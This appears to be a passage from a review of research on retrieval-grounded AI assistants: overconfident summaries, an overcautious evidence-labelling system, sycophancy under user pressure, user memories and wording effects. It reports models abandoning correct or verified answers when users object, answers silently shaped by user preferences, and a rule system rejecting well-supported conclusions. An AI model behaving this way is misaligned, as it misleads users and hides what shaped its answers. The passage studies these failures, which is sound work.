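Agents can't report limits they haven't seen. On the 65 questions, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters, for the rest. Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of the pages it cited, though its search results may have contained more text than the researchers could see. Visiting a page doesn't guarantee that an agent sees the limits stated there. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited, but another model read them and passed on only extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for.

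An agent that relies on abstracts may get an overconfident version of the research. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly thousands of articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the journals, while the sections were similar in the humanities and social science journals. Thelwall did not test whether assistants give more confident answers after reading only an abstract.

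Sometimes the limit is missing from the abstract. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of AI evaluation abstracts generalise from particular models to "AI" as a class. In the summarisation study, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already contained a generalised conclusion. An assistant could copy such an abstract accurately and still claim more than the experiment showed.

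To see whether reading more would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 of the questions. For some rewrites, the researchers gave the models the full text of the documents they had cited. For some, they told the models to state the setting of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and avoid conclusive language without clear support.

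For Luna, the share of conclusions that needed an important change was 29% originally, 26% with the instructions alone, 23% with the documents alone and 12% with both. For Sonnet 5, the corresponding shares were 61%, 44%, 51% and 25%. The instructions worked best when the model also had the documents it needed to follow them. They were more specific than the request for accuracy that had backfired in 2025, though the newer models may partly explain why they worked.

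The scale penalises only overstatement, so these scores don't measure whether the instructions made the reports too cautious. A report that answered every question with "the evidence is unclear" could score very well.

### When caution goes too far

If a 70-year-old asks about silverroot, "There isn't enough evidence to say" is a bad answer because it leaves out the trial in people of that age.

*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) found this kind of error in a system designed to match conclusions to their evidence. The study used 16 small collections of AI papers and 96 conclusions drawn from them. Human reviewers labelled 61 of the conclusions "moderate", meaning that the evidence directly supported them, and 35 "weak". A narrow conclusion that claimed only what a benchmark had measured still counted as moderate if the results supported it.

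The system used a language model to extract the evidence, then applied fixed rules to assign one of four labels, which were the original two plus "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence". It assigned "uncertain" if, for example, a collection lacked relevant validation outside the original setting. It allowed "moderate" only if at least two complementary kinds of paper supported the conclusion and no serious gap remained.

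The system correctly labelled 2 of the 61 moderate conclusions. It called 22 of the others weak, 16 uncertain and 21 insufficiently supported. Overall, it gave the correct label 3% of the time, while always answering "moderate" would have been right 64% of the time. Kimi-K2.6 was right 69% of the time when asked for a label without the rules.

The rules counted missing evidence for a broader claim against the narrow one. In the silverroot case, the lack of data on younger adults could change even "it probably lowers blood pressure in adults over 60" to "uncertain". A single trial, however good, could not be rated "moderate" because the rules required more than one kind of paper.

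To find the cause, Fu and colleagues gave the 96 conclusions directly to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash. They scored the labels with macro-F1, which averages performance on the "moderate" and "weak" labels and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged 0.530 when choosing between those two labels and 0.223 when choosing among all four. Telling them about gaps and limits in the evidence left the score almost unchanged at 0.219. The full system scored 0.041. By this measure, the extra labels account for 63% of the total drop, the information about gaps for 1% and the fixed rules for 36%.

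The 63% overstates the harm done by the extra labels. The human reviewers had used only two labels, so a model that answered "uncertain" was always marked wrong, even if the evidence was thin. When the researchers counted "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.647, above the 0.555 it got with two labels, while GPT-4o and Gemini Flash scored slightly lower than they had with two labels. Giving a model more ways to express doubt therefore does not necessarily make its judgement worse. The extra labels do not explain the fixed rules' errors, because the same merging would still leave 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions marked as weak.

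## Does evidence hold when the user disputes it?

In studies where a user disagrees with a professor or a textbook, the model usually sees only each side's claim, without reasons. A retrieval-grounded assistant also has passages that contain the reasons for its answer. If a user writes "No, it works for everyone" while the silverroot trial report is in the context, the assistant can reply that everyone in the trial was over 60.

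An assistant seems more likely to stand by its answer when the evidence directly settles the question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to keep their answers under pressure when they can check the user's claim, and to follow the user when checking takes a lot of effort and they have no verified answer of their own.

### Adding evidence under pressure

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses 770 claims from the two latest US National Climate Assessments, in which experts rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, had to work out the experts' rating for each claim.

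The models rated each claim with four amounts of evidence:

- the claim alone
- the claim and a description of the studies, observations and projections behind it
- all of that and a list of uncertainties and research gaps
- all of that and the experts' explanation of how confident they were

The researchers combined each of these with four prompts. The neutral prompt only asked for a rating. In the belief prompt, a user familiar with the field said the evidence was weak. In the sceptical prompt, the user said the rating seemed too high and asked if the model was overestimating. In the authority prompt, the user said that several researchers considered the evidence limited. In the last three prompts, the user argued for "low" if the experts had said "very high" or "high", and for "very high" if they had said "medium" or "low".

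Since the ratings have an order, some mistakes are worse than others. The ranked probability score takes this into account. Number the labels from 1 (very high) to 4 (low), let *p*ᵢ be the probability the model gives to label *i*, and let *y* be the experts' label. Then

RPS = Σₖ₌₁³ (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ − **1**[*y* ≤ *k*])²,

where **1**[*y* ≤ *k*] is 1 if the experts' label is among the first *k* and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better.

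If the experts said "high", a perfect forecast has running totals of 0, 1 and 1. The forecast (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) has running totals of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so it scores 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.06. A model that switches to the user's answer, "low", might forecast (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which scores 0² + 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45. If it had put the 0.8 on "medium" and 0.1 on "low", it would have scored 0.82.

More evidence generally improved both accuracy and this score when prompts were neutral, but under pressure the benefit depended on the model. The table shows the percentage of claims that each of four models rated correctly with the authority prompt.

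| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

Mistral had rated 52.9% of the bare claims correctly with the neutral prompt. Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 4.3% means it was mostly giving the user's answer. Deferring to a report that several researchers disagree is understandable when the prompt contains no evidence. It is much harder to justify in Gemma, which conceded more often when it had the evidence. Gemma's ranked probability score also got worse, meaning its ratings were further from the experts'.

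The most damaging kind of pressure also varied. On the bare claims, the authority prompt hardly affected Llama, but the sceptical prompt cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 14.7%.

A model that uses evidence well when nobody objects won't necessarily resist pressure. *BeliefScope* (2026) compared Llama and Qwen models and found that evidence affected Qwen's probabilities, choices and actions more than Llama's, but that the models' responses to pressure did not follow the same pattern.

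### Why research gaps may invite concession

Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainties presented on their own make it easier to interpret the evidence as the user does. This is plausible because the user says the evidence is limited, and the prompt contains a long passage about what scientists don't know. The system prompt also defines "low" confidence partly by limited sources and inconsistent findings, so that passage can seem to confirm the user's claim.

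But the experts already knew about those gaps when they chose "high". The list of gaps shows what is missing, but only the experts' explanation shows how much the gaps matter when weighed against the evidence. Someone who reads that the silverroot trial included nobody under 60 might say, "So it's basically unproven." That treats a limit on the claim as evidence against it, and an assistant that agrees has drawn the wrong conclusion from a limit it reported accurately.

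The explanation also fits the finding that models defer when they can't check a claim. A model can look up whether a study exists, but deciding whether a body of research deserves "high" or "medium" confidence takes judgement.

The numbers only partly support this explanation. Gemma lost 10.3 points when the researchers added the evidence to the prompt and another 4.9 when they then mentioned the gaps. Llama lost 4.3 points and then 4.6. The researchers didn't test neutral text of the same length, so the longer prompts alone may have made the models easier to sway.

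A better test would use the 183 claims that the experts rated medium or low. For these, the user argued for "very high", so the list of gaps contradicted the user and should have made the model less likely to concede. If adding the gaps made the model concede more often on these claims too, the explanation would be wrong.

### When the prompt nearly gives the answer

The recovery in the table's last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the experts' explanations use the same standard terms that the model has to choose from, such as "high confidence", and so come close to stating the answer. The experts had also rated 415 of the 770 claims "high", so a program that always answered "high" would score 53.9%, whatever the user said. Even with these explanations, Mistral and Qwen scored only slightly higher than that, and Llama and Gemma scored lower. Qwen2.5 32B did better, at 66.5%.

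The same baseline explains why the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, seemed unaffected by pressure. It scored 54.2% on the bare claims with both the neutral and the authority prompts, while the larger Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, fell to 0.0% with the authority prompt. The smallest model was probably answering "high" almost every time, whatever the user said, and there is no sign that it was assessing the evidence.

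The 4-billion-parameter model's answers also gave little hint of conflict. The researchers measured how widely each model spread its probability across the labels, using

variance = Σᵥ (*v* − *μ*)² · *p*ᵥ,

where *v* is a label's place on the scale and *μ* is the average place. A model that put 90% on one label and 10% on the next would score 0.09. Gemma 3 4B scored between 0.073 and 0.092 across the conditions, so it remained sure of its answer even when that answer was the user's. DeepSeek's reasoning-trained version of Qwen 32B scored 0.205–0.285, compared with 0.067–0.093 for the ordinary version, so its probabilities showed more doubt.

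Some of this concession was obedience, because each of the three pressure prompts ended with "Please rate it accordingly", which is close to an instruction to adopt the user's rating. The sceptical prompt was also rather odd, because the user objected to a rating that the model had not yet given. All the prompts were single messages, and the models were small and answered with one letter. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes models give in than about how often current assistants do so.

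Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, used larger models, written answers and questions with a definite answer. They tested five open models, with 24 to 235 billion parameters, on 500 medical questions. For each question, a model wrote a plausible false claim, and a physician checked it. In half the trials, the system prompt contained the correct answer and described it as verified. In some trials the user made the false claim along with the question (single-turn), and in others the user made it after the model had answered correctly (multi-turn). The study also varied the user's role and evidence and used ten repetitions, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

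| When the user made the false claim | Gave in with the verified answer | Gave in without it | Increase in odds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 1.34% | 3.73% | 4.93 times |
| After a correct answer | 6.30% | 7.80% | 2.30 times |

The odds increase more than the percentages suggest because the statistical model compares trials with the same question and language model, while the percentages average over many questions on which models almost never gave in. The multi-turn percentages also leave out trials with a wrong first answer, which were more common without the verified answer, so the two columns cover somewhat different questions.

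Evidence clearly helped, and the models kept most of their answers. But in 6.3% of the multi-turn trials, models abandoned a correct answer that their instructions described as verified. Ordinary retrieval would probably help less, since retrieved passages may not contain the answer and are seldom labeled as verified.

The disputed question affected the odds of giving in more than the model did. A one-standard-deviation increase in a question's susceptibility multiplied those odds by about 16 in multi-turn trials and 67 in single-turn trials. The same increase in a model's susceptibility multiplied them by 5.6 and 3.2, though these estimates are rough because only five models were tested. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since GPT-OSS 120B gave in during 0.4% of multi-turn trials and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B during 14.1%.

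Models gave in most often on epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a disease. They did so 16.6% of the time, against 1.8–5.5% for the other categories. A model can check a claimed symptom against other facts about the disease, but it can't work out the number of patients that way. However, the rate was still 13.7% when the prompt contained the verified answer, so the difficulty of checking doesn't fully explain the result. A benchmark with few epidemiology and risk-factor questions will make every model look steadier.

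Persuasive text that contradicts the evidence can still mislead newer models. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on 31 cases in which a sales pitch conflicted with other information. The pitch misled every model in at least 87% of the cases. A procedure that tied the decision to the evidence recovered 81–90% of them, so the models could use the other information when required to. The pitch came from an interested party, who may not have been the user. Unsupported claims of authority seem less effective, at least on some recent models. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to users who made such claims 5.3% of the time when they were wrong and 55.5% of the time when they were right.

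### How the user objects

In the medical study, the effect of fabricated evidence depended on when the user presented it. When the false claim came with the question, models adopted it 2.0% of the time if the user cited nothing, 2.5% if the user cited an invented study, and 3.1% if the user cited invented guidelines and a consensus of experts. When the user made the claim in objecting to an answer, the rate fell from 8.7% with no source to 6.6% with the invented study and 5.7% with the guidelines and consensus.

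Ping and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered can use its second reply to examine the user's source. Two of the models wrote out reasoning that the researchers could classify, and it fits this account. When the user cited sources, 24.1% of the sentences in that reasoning assessed the user's claim and evidence if the objection came after the first answer, compared with 18.2% if everything arrived together.

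The invented sources may also have seemed to make models give in less often partly because they came with a less effective objection. Users without a source said "I don't think that's right" and ended by asking if the model was sure, while users with sources said that they disagreed and asked it to reconsider. In the study of models at different stages of training, a challenge almost identical to the one without a source made every later version give up more correct answers than its base. Not every model gave in less often when users cited invented sources. Qwen2.5 72B gave in 7.9% of the time with no source and 12.6% with one invented study.

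Models rarely gave in when they spent little of their reasoning re-examining their earlier answer, but they gave in about 77% of the time when re-examination took up more than 40% of their reasoning. Dwelling on a previous answer may lead a model to abandon it, but it is just as possible that a model already moving toward the user's view writes more about what it got wrong.

Users who claimed expertise were also more likely to change the models' answers. Compared with a layperson who had read something online, a user claiming to be a physician had 2.62 times the odds of success, a medical student 2.19 times and a nurse 1.23 times. Surprisingly, students did better than nurses. The students cited their coursework and the nurses cited their experience, so the models may have responded to the implied support of a textbook as much as to the person's rank.

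*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of an objection and a rival answer more directly, using financial questions. It tested eight models on FinanceBench, which supplies extracts from company filings and asks for facts or calculations. In the "rebuttal" condition, the user rejected the model's answer, right or wrong, and asked for another attempt. In the "contradiction" condition, the user also proposed a wrong answer. The last column covers a third condition, in which the prompt included invented information about the user that favoured a wrong answer.

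| Model | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | User's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.62 or 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
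| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

(The paper gives two different figures for Sonnet in the last column.)

Average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.77 after a rebuttal and to 0.71 after a contradiction. The paper calls these drops low to modest, which is fair for the rebuttals and fits the idea that models hold firm when they can check their answers, as they can here by redoing calculations from the filings. But the average obscures a large difference between models. When the user proposed a wrong answer, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.45, while GPT-5.2's did not fall, although both had the same filings.

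The drops were also larger when models had to find the filings themselves. On Finance Agent, the benchmark that required this, contradictions lowered average accuracy from 0.52 to 0.37 and Kimi's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.22.

### Preferences and memories

On FinanceBench, the preferences lowered accuracy more than open disagreement did, to an average of about 0.4. A language model wrote them after seeing the correct answer, with instructions to sway the assistant. In one, the user was a senior analyst who could approve or reject the company's AI tools and had reported AI assistants for calculating Palantir's annual growth at over 18%. An assistant that lowers its figure to suit this user has clearly given in to pressure.

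In another case, the user's team had its own simplified formula for how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. An assistant that uses that formula may be giving the team the number it wants, but the benchmark marks the answer wrong because it differs from the standard calculation. The benchmark's scores therefore combine sycophancy with reasonable adaptation to a user's definitions, in unknown proportions.

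Either way, the assistant should say what it has done. Depending on the model, assistants acknowledged that the preferences had influenced their answer in only 23–49% of the FinanceBench answers. Without a note such as "by your team's formula", a user can't tell that there is also a standard figure to ask for.

Some models had apparently treated the preferences as information. When the researchers attached a reliability score of 0.05 to the preferences and 0.95 to the relevant financial material, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.83. GPT-5 Nano's barely changed, going from 0.47 to 0.46.

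A user's preferences can also reach a model through retrieval. Assistants with long-term memory store statements from earlier conversations and search them when the user asks something new, so the retrieved material may be the user's own past opinions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish memories they should use from those they should ignore.

In a preliminary experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered factual questions with and without a memory of a mistake the user had made. For example, the user had once said that their school taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. Such memories lowered the model's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers that matched the mistake from 24.3% to 52.3%. The users were not objecting to anything or asking for agreement, so the result is easier to explain as the model giving their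 word too much weight than as it yielding to insistence.

The full benchmark has five tasks. In three of them, the assistant should not let a memory decide the answer, because the question is factual, the memory applies to a different situation, or verified evidence contradicts it. In the other two, the assistant should use the memory, either to personalise its advice or to follow the user's latest preference instead of an outdated one, so it can't score well by ignoring every memory.

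The conflict task comes closest to a dispute over evidence. One example concerns a user's favourite laptop and a rival with better specifications. When given the whole earlier conversation, Qwen3 8B followed the evidence in 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 59.7%.

Xiang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek "Are you sure?" after its answers. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by 10–28 points, depending on the memory system. They conclude that the question reinforces the influence of memories. But accuracy fell by 22–46 points on personalised advice, where following the memory is correct. A simpler explanation is that the model gave up good answers because somebody questioned them.

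### Whether the evidence reached the model

An answer that agrees with the user may look like capitulation when the opposing evidence was never in the context. MemSyco-Bench shows how much this matters, because it recorded what each memory system had retrieved. The table shows Qwen3 8B's results on the conflict task with Mem0, one of the systems tested.

| What Mem0 retrieved | Share of cases | Correct answers |
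|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 3.3% | 70.0% |
| Evidence and the user's preference | 40.5% | 36.4% |
| The user's preference only | 51.5% | 6.5% |

The preference seems to have pulled the model away from evidence it had, although the top row covers too few cases to give a precise figure. But in half the cases, the model had no evidence. LightMem, another system, retrieved only the preference in 89% of cases, and Qwen got all of those wrong. A-Mem always retrieved both the preference and the evidence, and Qwen still answered only 25.9% correctly, so the model was at fault there. With A-Mem, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 82.6% correctly.

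*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a working institutional system, does not make this distinction. The United Nations' computing centre built the system to answer questions from World Bank documents. It runs on Apertus, an open Swiss model, and the auditors compared it with GPT-5 using the same retrieval software. Users in this test built a false premise into a question of the form "Given that [claim], [question]", rather than disputing an answer. One premise was that new jobs in Bangladesh had moved into more productive sectors, when according to the source they had moved into less productive ones.

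Across 110 questions containing a false premise, Apertus corrected the premise 7.3% of the time and GPT-5 18.2%. When the auditors added a politically loaded remark, GPT-5 corrected the premise more often, 30.0% of the time with right-leaning remarks and 26.4% with left-leaning ones. The auditors suggest that loaded language marks the claim as contested and leads the system to consult the documents more carefully. Apertus's correction rate changed little (10.0% and 10.9%), and neither system showed a clear political bias.

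The audit reports the first result as Apertus accepting 92.7% of false premises, which is probably too harsh. The marking instructions count any answer that doesn't challenge the premise as a failure, which would include an answer that says the documents don't cover the subject. GPT-5 gave such an answer to a question about an electrification fund, while Apertus misled the user by inventing a meaning for the fund's initials and agreeing with the false premise.

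Both systems also did badly when the premise was true. Apertus answered 13.6% of those questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 21.8%. Without retrieval, GPT-5 answered 67.3% correctly. Poor retrieval may have given the two systems little information to answer from, or documents about something else.

The auditors tried to account for this by looking only at questions that a system had answered correctly when given the true premise. On those questions, Apertus failed to correct the false premise in 8 of 15 cases and GPT-5 in 13 of 24. The gap between the systems disappears, but the samples are too small to show that the systems perform equally well.

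Even this comparison doesn't prove that the system had the evidence. The true version of the Bangladesh question says that the jobs had moved into less productive sectors, then asks what kind of sectors they had moved into. A model can answer by repeating the question, which may also be how GPT-5 did so well without any documents. To find out whether the system followed the user over the evidence, the auditors would have to check, for each question, whether the retrieved passages included the one that contradicts the premise.

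## How much does the wording of questions and instructions change the answer?

Wording can influence an answer in ways other than false premises like those in the World Bank audit, and not every change in the answer is a fault. The table separates three kinds of wording by how the assistant should respond to them. In the table, "operator" means the company that runs the assistant.

| Kind of wording | Example | What the assistant should do |
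|---|---|---|
| Surface style (formality, politeness, spelling) | "hey does silveroot lower blood presure" | Give the same answer |
| Framing (what the question takes for granted) | "Why does silverroot work at any age?" | Notice the assumption and correct it |
| The operator's source policy | "Answer from our product guide" | Change which source it relies on |

### Slang, courtesy and typing errors

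Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested how the surface style of a question affects the answer. They took questions from four collections, two of which came from real Google and Bing searches, and had GPT-4o mini make them less formal, harder to read or more polite. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" They also made versions with random typing errors and others translated into Afrikaans and back. Each kind of change covered 5,000 questions per collection. Nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, then answered from the five passages the retrieval software ranked highest.

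The losses began in retrieval. The researchers scored how often the top five passages contained the answer, and this score fell by an average of 16.7% with one retriever, Contriever, and 13.3% with a newer one, ModernBERT Embed. These percentages are relative. On the Bing questions, for example, informal wording cut Contriever's score by 40.4%, from 0.25 to about 0.15. Politeness lowered the score least, by an average of 6.5%, compared with 18.5% for typing errors and 19.6% for translation into Afrikaans and back.

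Chatty phrases and misspellings can change the vector that a retriever computes from the question. The right passages mostly stayed in the ranking, but lower down. With typing errors, Contriever's loss was 22.2% measured over the top five passages and 12.0% over the top 100. A model that receives only five passages still can't use one ranked thirtieth.

The share of responses containing the correct answer also fell, by an average of 16.5%. To find out how much of this came from retrieval, Cao and colleagues ran the models without passages. On PopQA, a collection of simple questions about named people and things, the average loss was 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it. Informal wording made hardly any difference without retrieval, so the models evidently understood the informal questions. This is good evidence that the search goes wrong first. However, a system that loses more from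 careless wording can still give better answers overall, so these results don't show that people who type carelessly should turn retrieval off.

The losses look larger than they are for two reasons. First, translation sometimes changed the name the question was about as well as the style, turning HMS Blankney into "HMS Blankey". Translation also produced the largest losses in answers, averaging between 22.2% and 33.9% depending on the collection. Second, the scoring looked for the exact words of the reference answer. When GPT-5 mini judged the largest Qwen model's answers to the Bing questions instead, the loss from informal wording was 4.1% rather than 20.7%, and the loss from polite wording was 1.8% rather than 16.6%. Many of the answers counted as lost were probably correct but phrased differently. On PopQA, though, the two scoring methods gave similar losses from informal wording (11.8%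 and 10.7%), so informal wording did reduce correct answers there.

Larger models reduced the loss from some wording changes but not others. Between the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the loss from hard-to-read PopQA questions fell from 22.4% to 16.3%, while the loss from translation stayed at about 33%. Adding a reranker raised one model's answer scores by 8.5% on the reworded questions and 1.8% on the originals, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

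### When one bad query leads to another

An assistant that runs several searches in a row has more chances to be misled by how a question is written. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested systems in which the model decides when to search and what to search for. Spelling errors reduced the accuracy of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

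They also asked 12 people to reword 600 questions. The reworded questions were shorter than the originals and lowered scores about as much as misspellings did. In a test with Contriever, QwQ scored 59.2% on the original questions, 45.8% on misspelled ones and 43.4% on the reworded ones. Rewording also changed the model's decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases.

One question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The model's first two searches were nearly identical for the original question and a person's rewording of it. With the reworded question, the model then searched for "harvest 3000 years movie director" and next added "korean", although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is an Ethiopian film. Neither of these later searches found a useful document.

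Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which unusual wording makes queries drift, drifting queries miss documents, and missed documents lead to wrong answers. The example fits, but their evidence for the whole chain is correlational and gets weaker toward the end. The absolute correlation was 0.35 between drift and missed documents but only 0.20 between missed documents and lost accuracy, so something else must account for much of the loss.

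Both models tested in the older studies are well behind the frontier, and evidence on newer ones is thin. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a search system for a catalogue of geographic data. On paraphrased questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77 and 74 for correctness, ahead of the catalogue's own retrieval system at 66, although that system had done better than they did in the main comparison. Most of the retrieval system's remaining errors came from missing or incomplete material, not from invented claims, as in the older studies. But the paraphrased questions were simpler than those in the main comparison, and Claude had written the paraphrases, so the wording may not explain the change in ranking.

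Tone alone seems to have little effect on some models' answers when no retrieval is involved, and politeness does not consistently improve them. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each of several tones. It averaged 88.63% with a sycophantic tone and 88.47% with a very polite one, a smaller difference than between repeated runs in the same tone. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which covers five models and three languages, reports a range of 11.5% across tones for Llama 3 and much less sensitivity in GPT-4o mini.

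### Questions that take something for granted

A misspelled question about silverroot still asks whether it works, but "Why does silverroot work at any age?" takes that for granted.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows how much wording can matter in one small model, Minerva 7B. It tested 25 facts, presenting a matching falsehood for each in five ways. The model gave 18 wrong answers out of 25 when the question presupposed the falsehood, but only one to four with each of the other framings. The model therefore usually had the right answer available, but often didn't use it when the question presupposed the falsehood.

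Framing also varies in degree. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) arranges prompts on a five-step scale. At the lowest step, a user asks whether a claim is true. At the next, the user mentions having heard interesting things about it. At the highest, the user asks for an article, with evidence, to make people aware of the "fact". Because that last prompt is also an instruction, an assistant that wrote one-sided copy about silverroot would be doing what the user asked, but it should still say that the trial covered only people over 60.

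In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested whether the framing of a prompt affects which sources an assistant finds. They collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. For each claim, they wrote three prompts as if from a fact-checker trying to verify it and three as if from a believer seeking confirmation. They entered all 600 prompts into each of four assistants through its website, with search switched on.

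The researchers rated the cited websites using Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets, and their own categories for sites such as government pages. They also split each reply into factual statements and had a model check them against the cited pages. In the table, the first figure is for the fact-checker and the second for the believer.

| Assistant | Cited sources rated credible | Cited sources rated unreliable | Statements supported by credible sources |
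|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.1% → 75.2% | 1.8% → 2.7% | 78.1% → 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% → 69.9% | 1.9% → 2.2% | 76.6% → 74.4% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% → 86.3% | 0.8% → 0.6% | 80.4% → 81.7% |
| Qwen Chat | 81.1% → 78.9% | 1.0% → 1.1% | 72.9% → 70.4% |

Vykopal and colleagues conclude that wording a question as a believer would slightly increases exposure to unreliable sources, especially in the OpenAI models. Most differences point that way, but they are small, and the confidence intervals for the two roles overlap for every assistant and every measure. Comparing the roles claim by claim might have detected a small effect more reliably. The subject mattered more than the framing, with unreliable sites making up 4.6% of GPT-4o's rated sources on the war in Ukraine and 1.3% on health.

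These results are reassuring about the sources, but none of the three measures records whether the assistant told the believer that the claim was false. An assistant could cite an excellent website for several true statements without correcting the false claim. The choice of claims probably also improved the results, because fact-checkers had already debunked all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of chats, but nobody has written a debunking page for most of the doubtful things people ask about. Because the searches were live, the audit also can't separate the effect of the user's hypothesis on the search from its effect on how the assistant read the results.

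### How often people ask leading questions

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. About 23% of messages asking about treatments were leading questions, and about 33% of conversations with a message about treatments contained at least one of these leading questions. A language model labelled the messages, and a person who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 88.

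Their definition of a leading question is broad. "Will this drug work for my condition?" counts because it names a treatment, whereas "What would be the best drug?" does not. Even a sensible question such as "Will silverroot work for my blood pressure?" is therefore leading. To find out how many were risky, two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions. One considered 26 of the proposed treatments inappropriate and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18. If that share is representative, very roughly one treatment message in 20 leads toward a treatment both clinicians would reject.

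That is common enough to matter in a product with millions of users. In one conversation, a parent wanted to carry out a medical procedure on a child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, then explained how to do it. The study wasn't designed to measure how often chatbots go along with leading questions, and its conversations came from public collections, whose users may not be typical.

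### One altered sentence and two policies

The operator's instructions usually matter more than the user's spelling, because they can specify what the assistant should do when a document conflicts with its built-in knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions change the answers of 15 systems.

For each question, the researchers took a passage that supported the correct answer and changed one statement so that the passage supported a chosen wrong answer. For example, "founded in Northbridge" might become "founded in Southbridge". The systems answered under one of two policies. The strict policy told them to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive policy allowed them to use the documents but told them to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with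 well-known facts".

A model might give the wrong answer simply because it never knew the right one. The researchers therefore first asked every question without documents and let *K* be the set that the model answered correctly. The misleading rate is

MR = (1/|*K*|) · Σ **1**[the answer matches the planted answer and not the correct one],

where the sum counts the questions in *K* that meet the condition. If a model answers 800 questions correctly unaided and gives the planted answer to 160 of them after reading the altered passages, its misleading rate is 20%.

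The table shows averages on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The commercial group includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The search agents are models trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching, but here every system received fixed passages.

| Group | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, permissive | Accuracy with unaltered passages, strict | Accuracy with unaltered passages, permissive |
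|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial systems | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Four search agents | 48.0% | 37.5% | 83.1% | 83.3% |

Across all 15 systems, the strict policy raised the misleading rate by an average of 11.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 13.5 on HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several passages), and 10.9 on SearchQA. The rate rose for every system on every dataset. With unaltered passages, the policy made almost no difference to average accuracy, so a developer who tested the two policies only on such passages would see no reason to prefer either.

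The pattern also held for medical exam questions. The strict policy raised GPT-5.6's misleading rate from 9.8% to 21.4% on questions in English and from 10.6% to 23.1% on a different set in Chinese.

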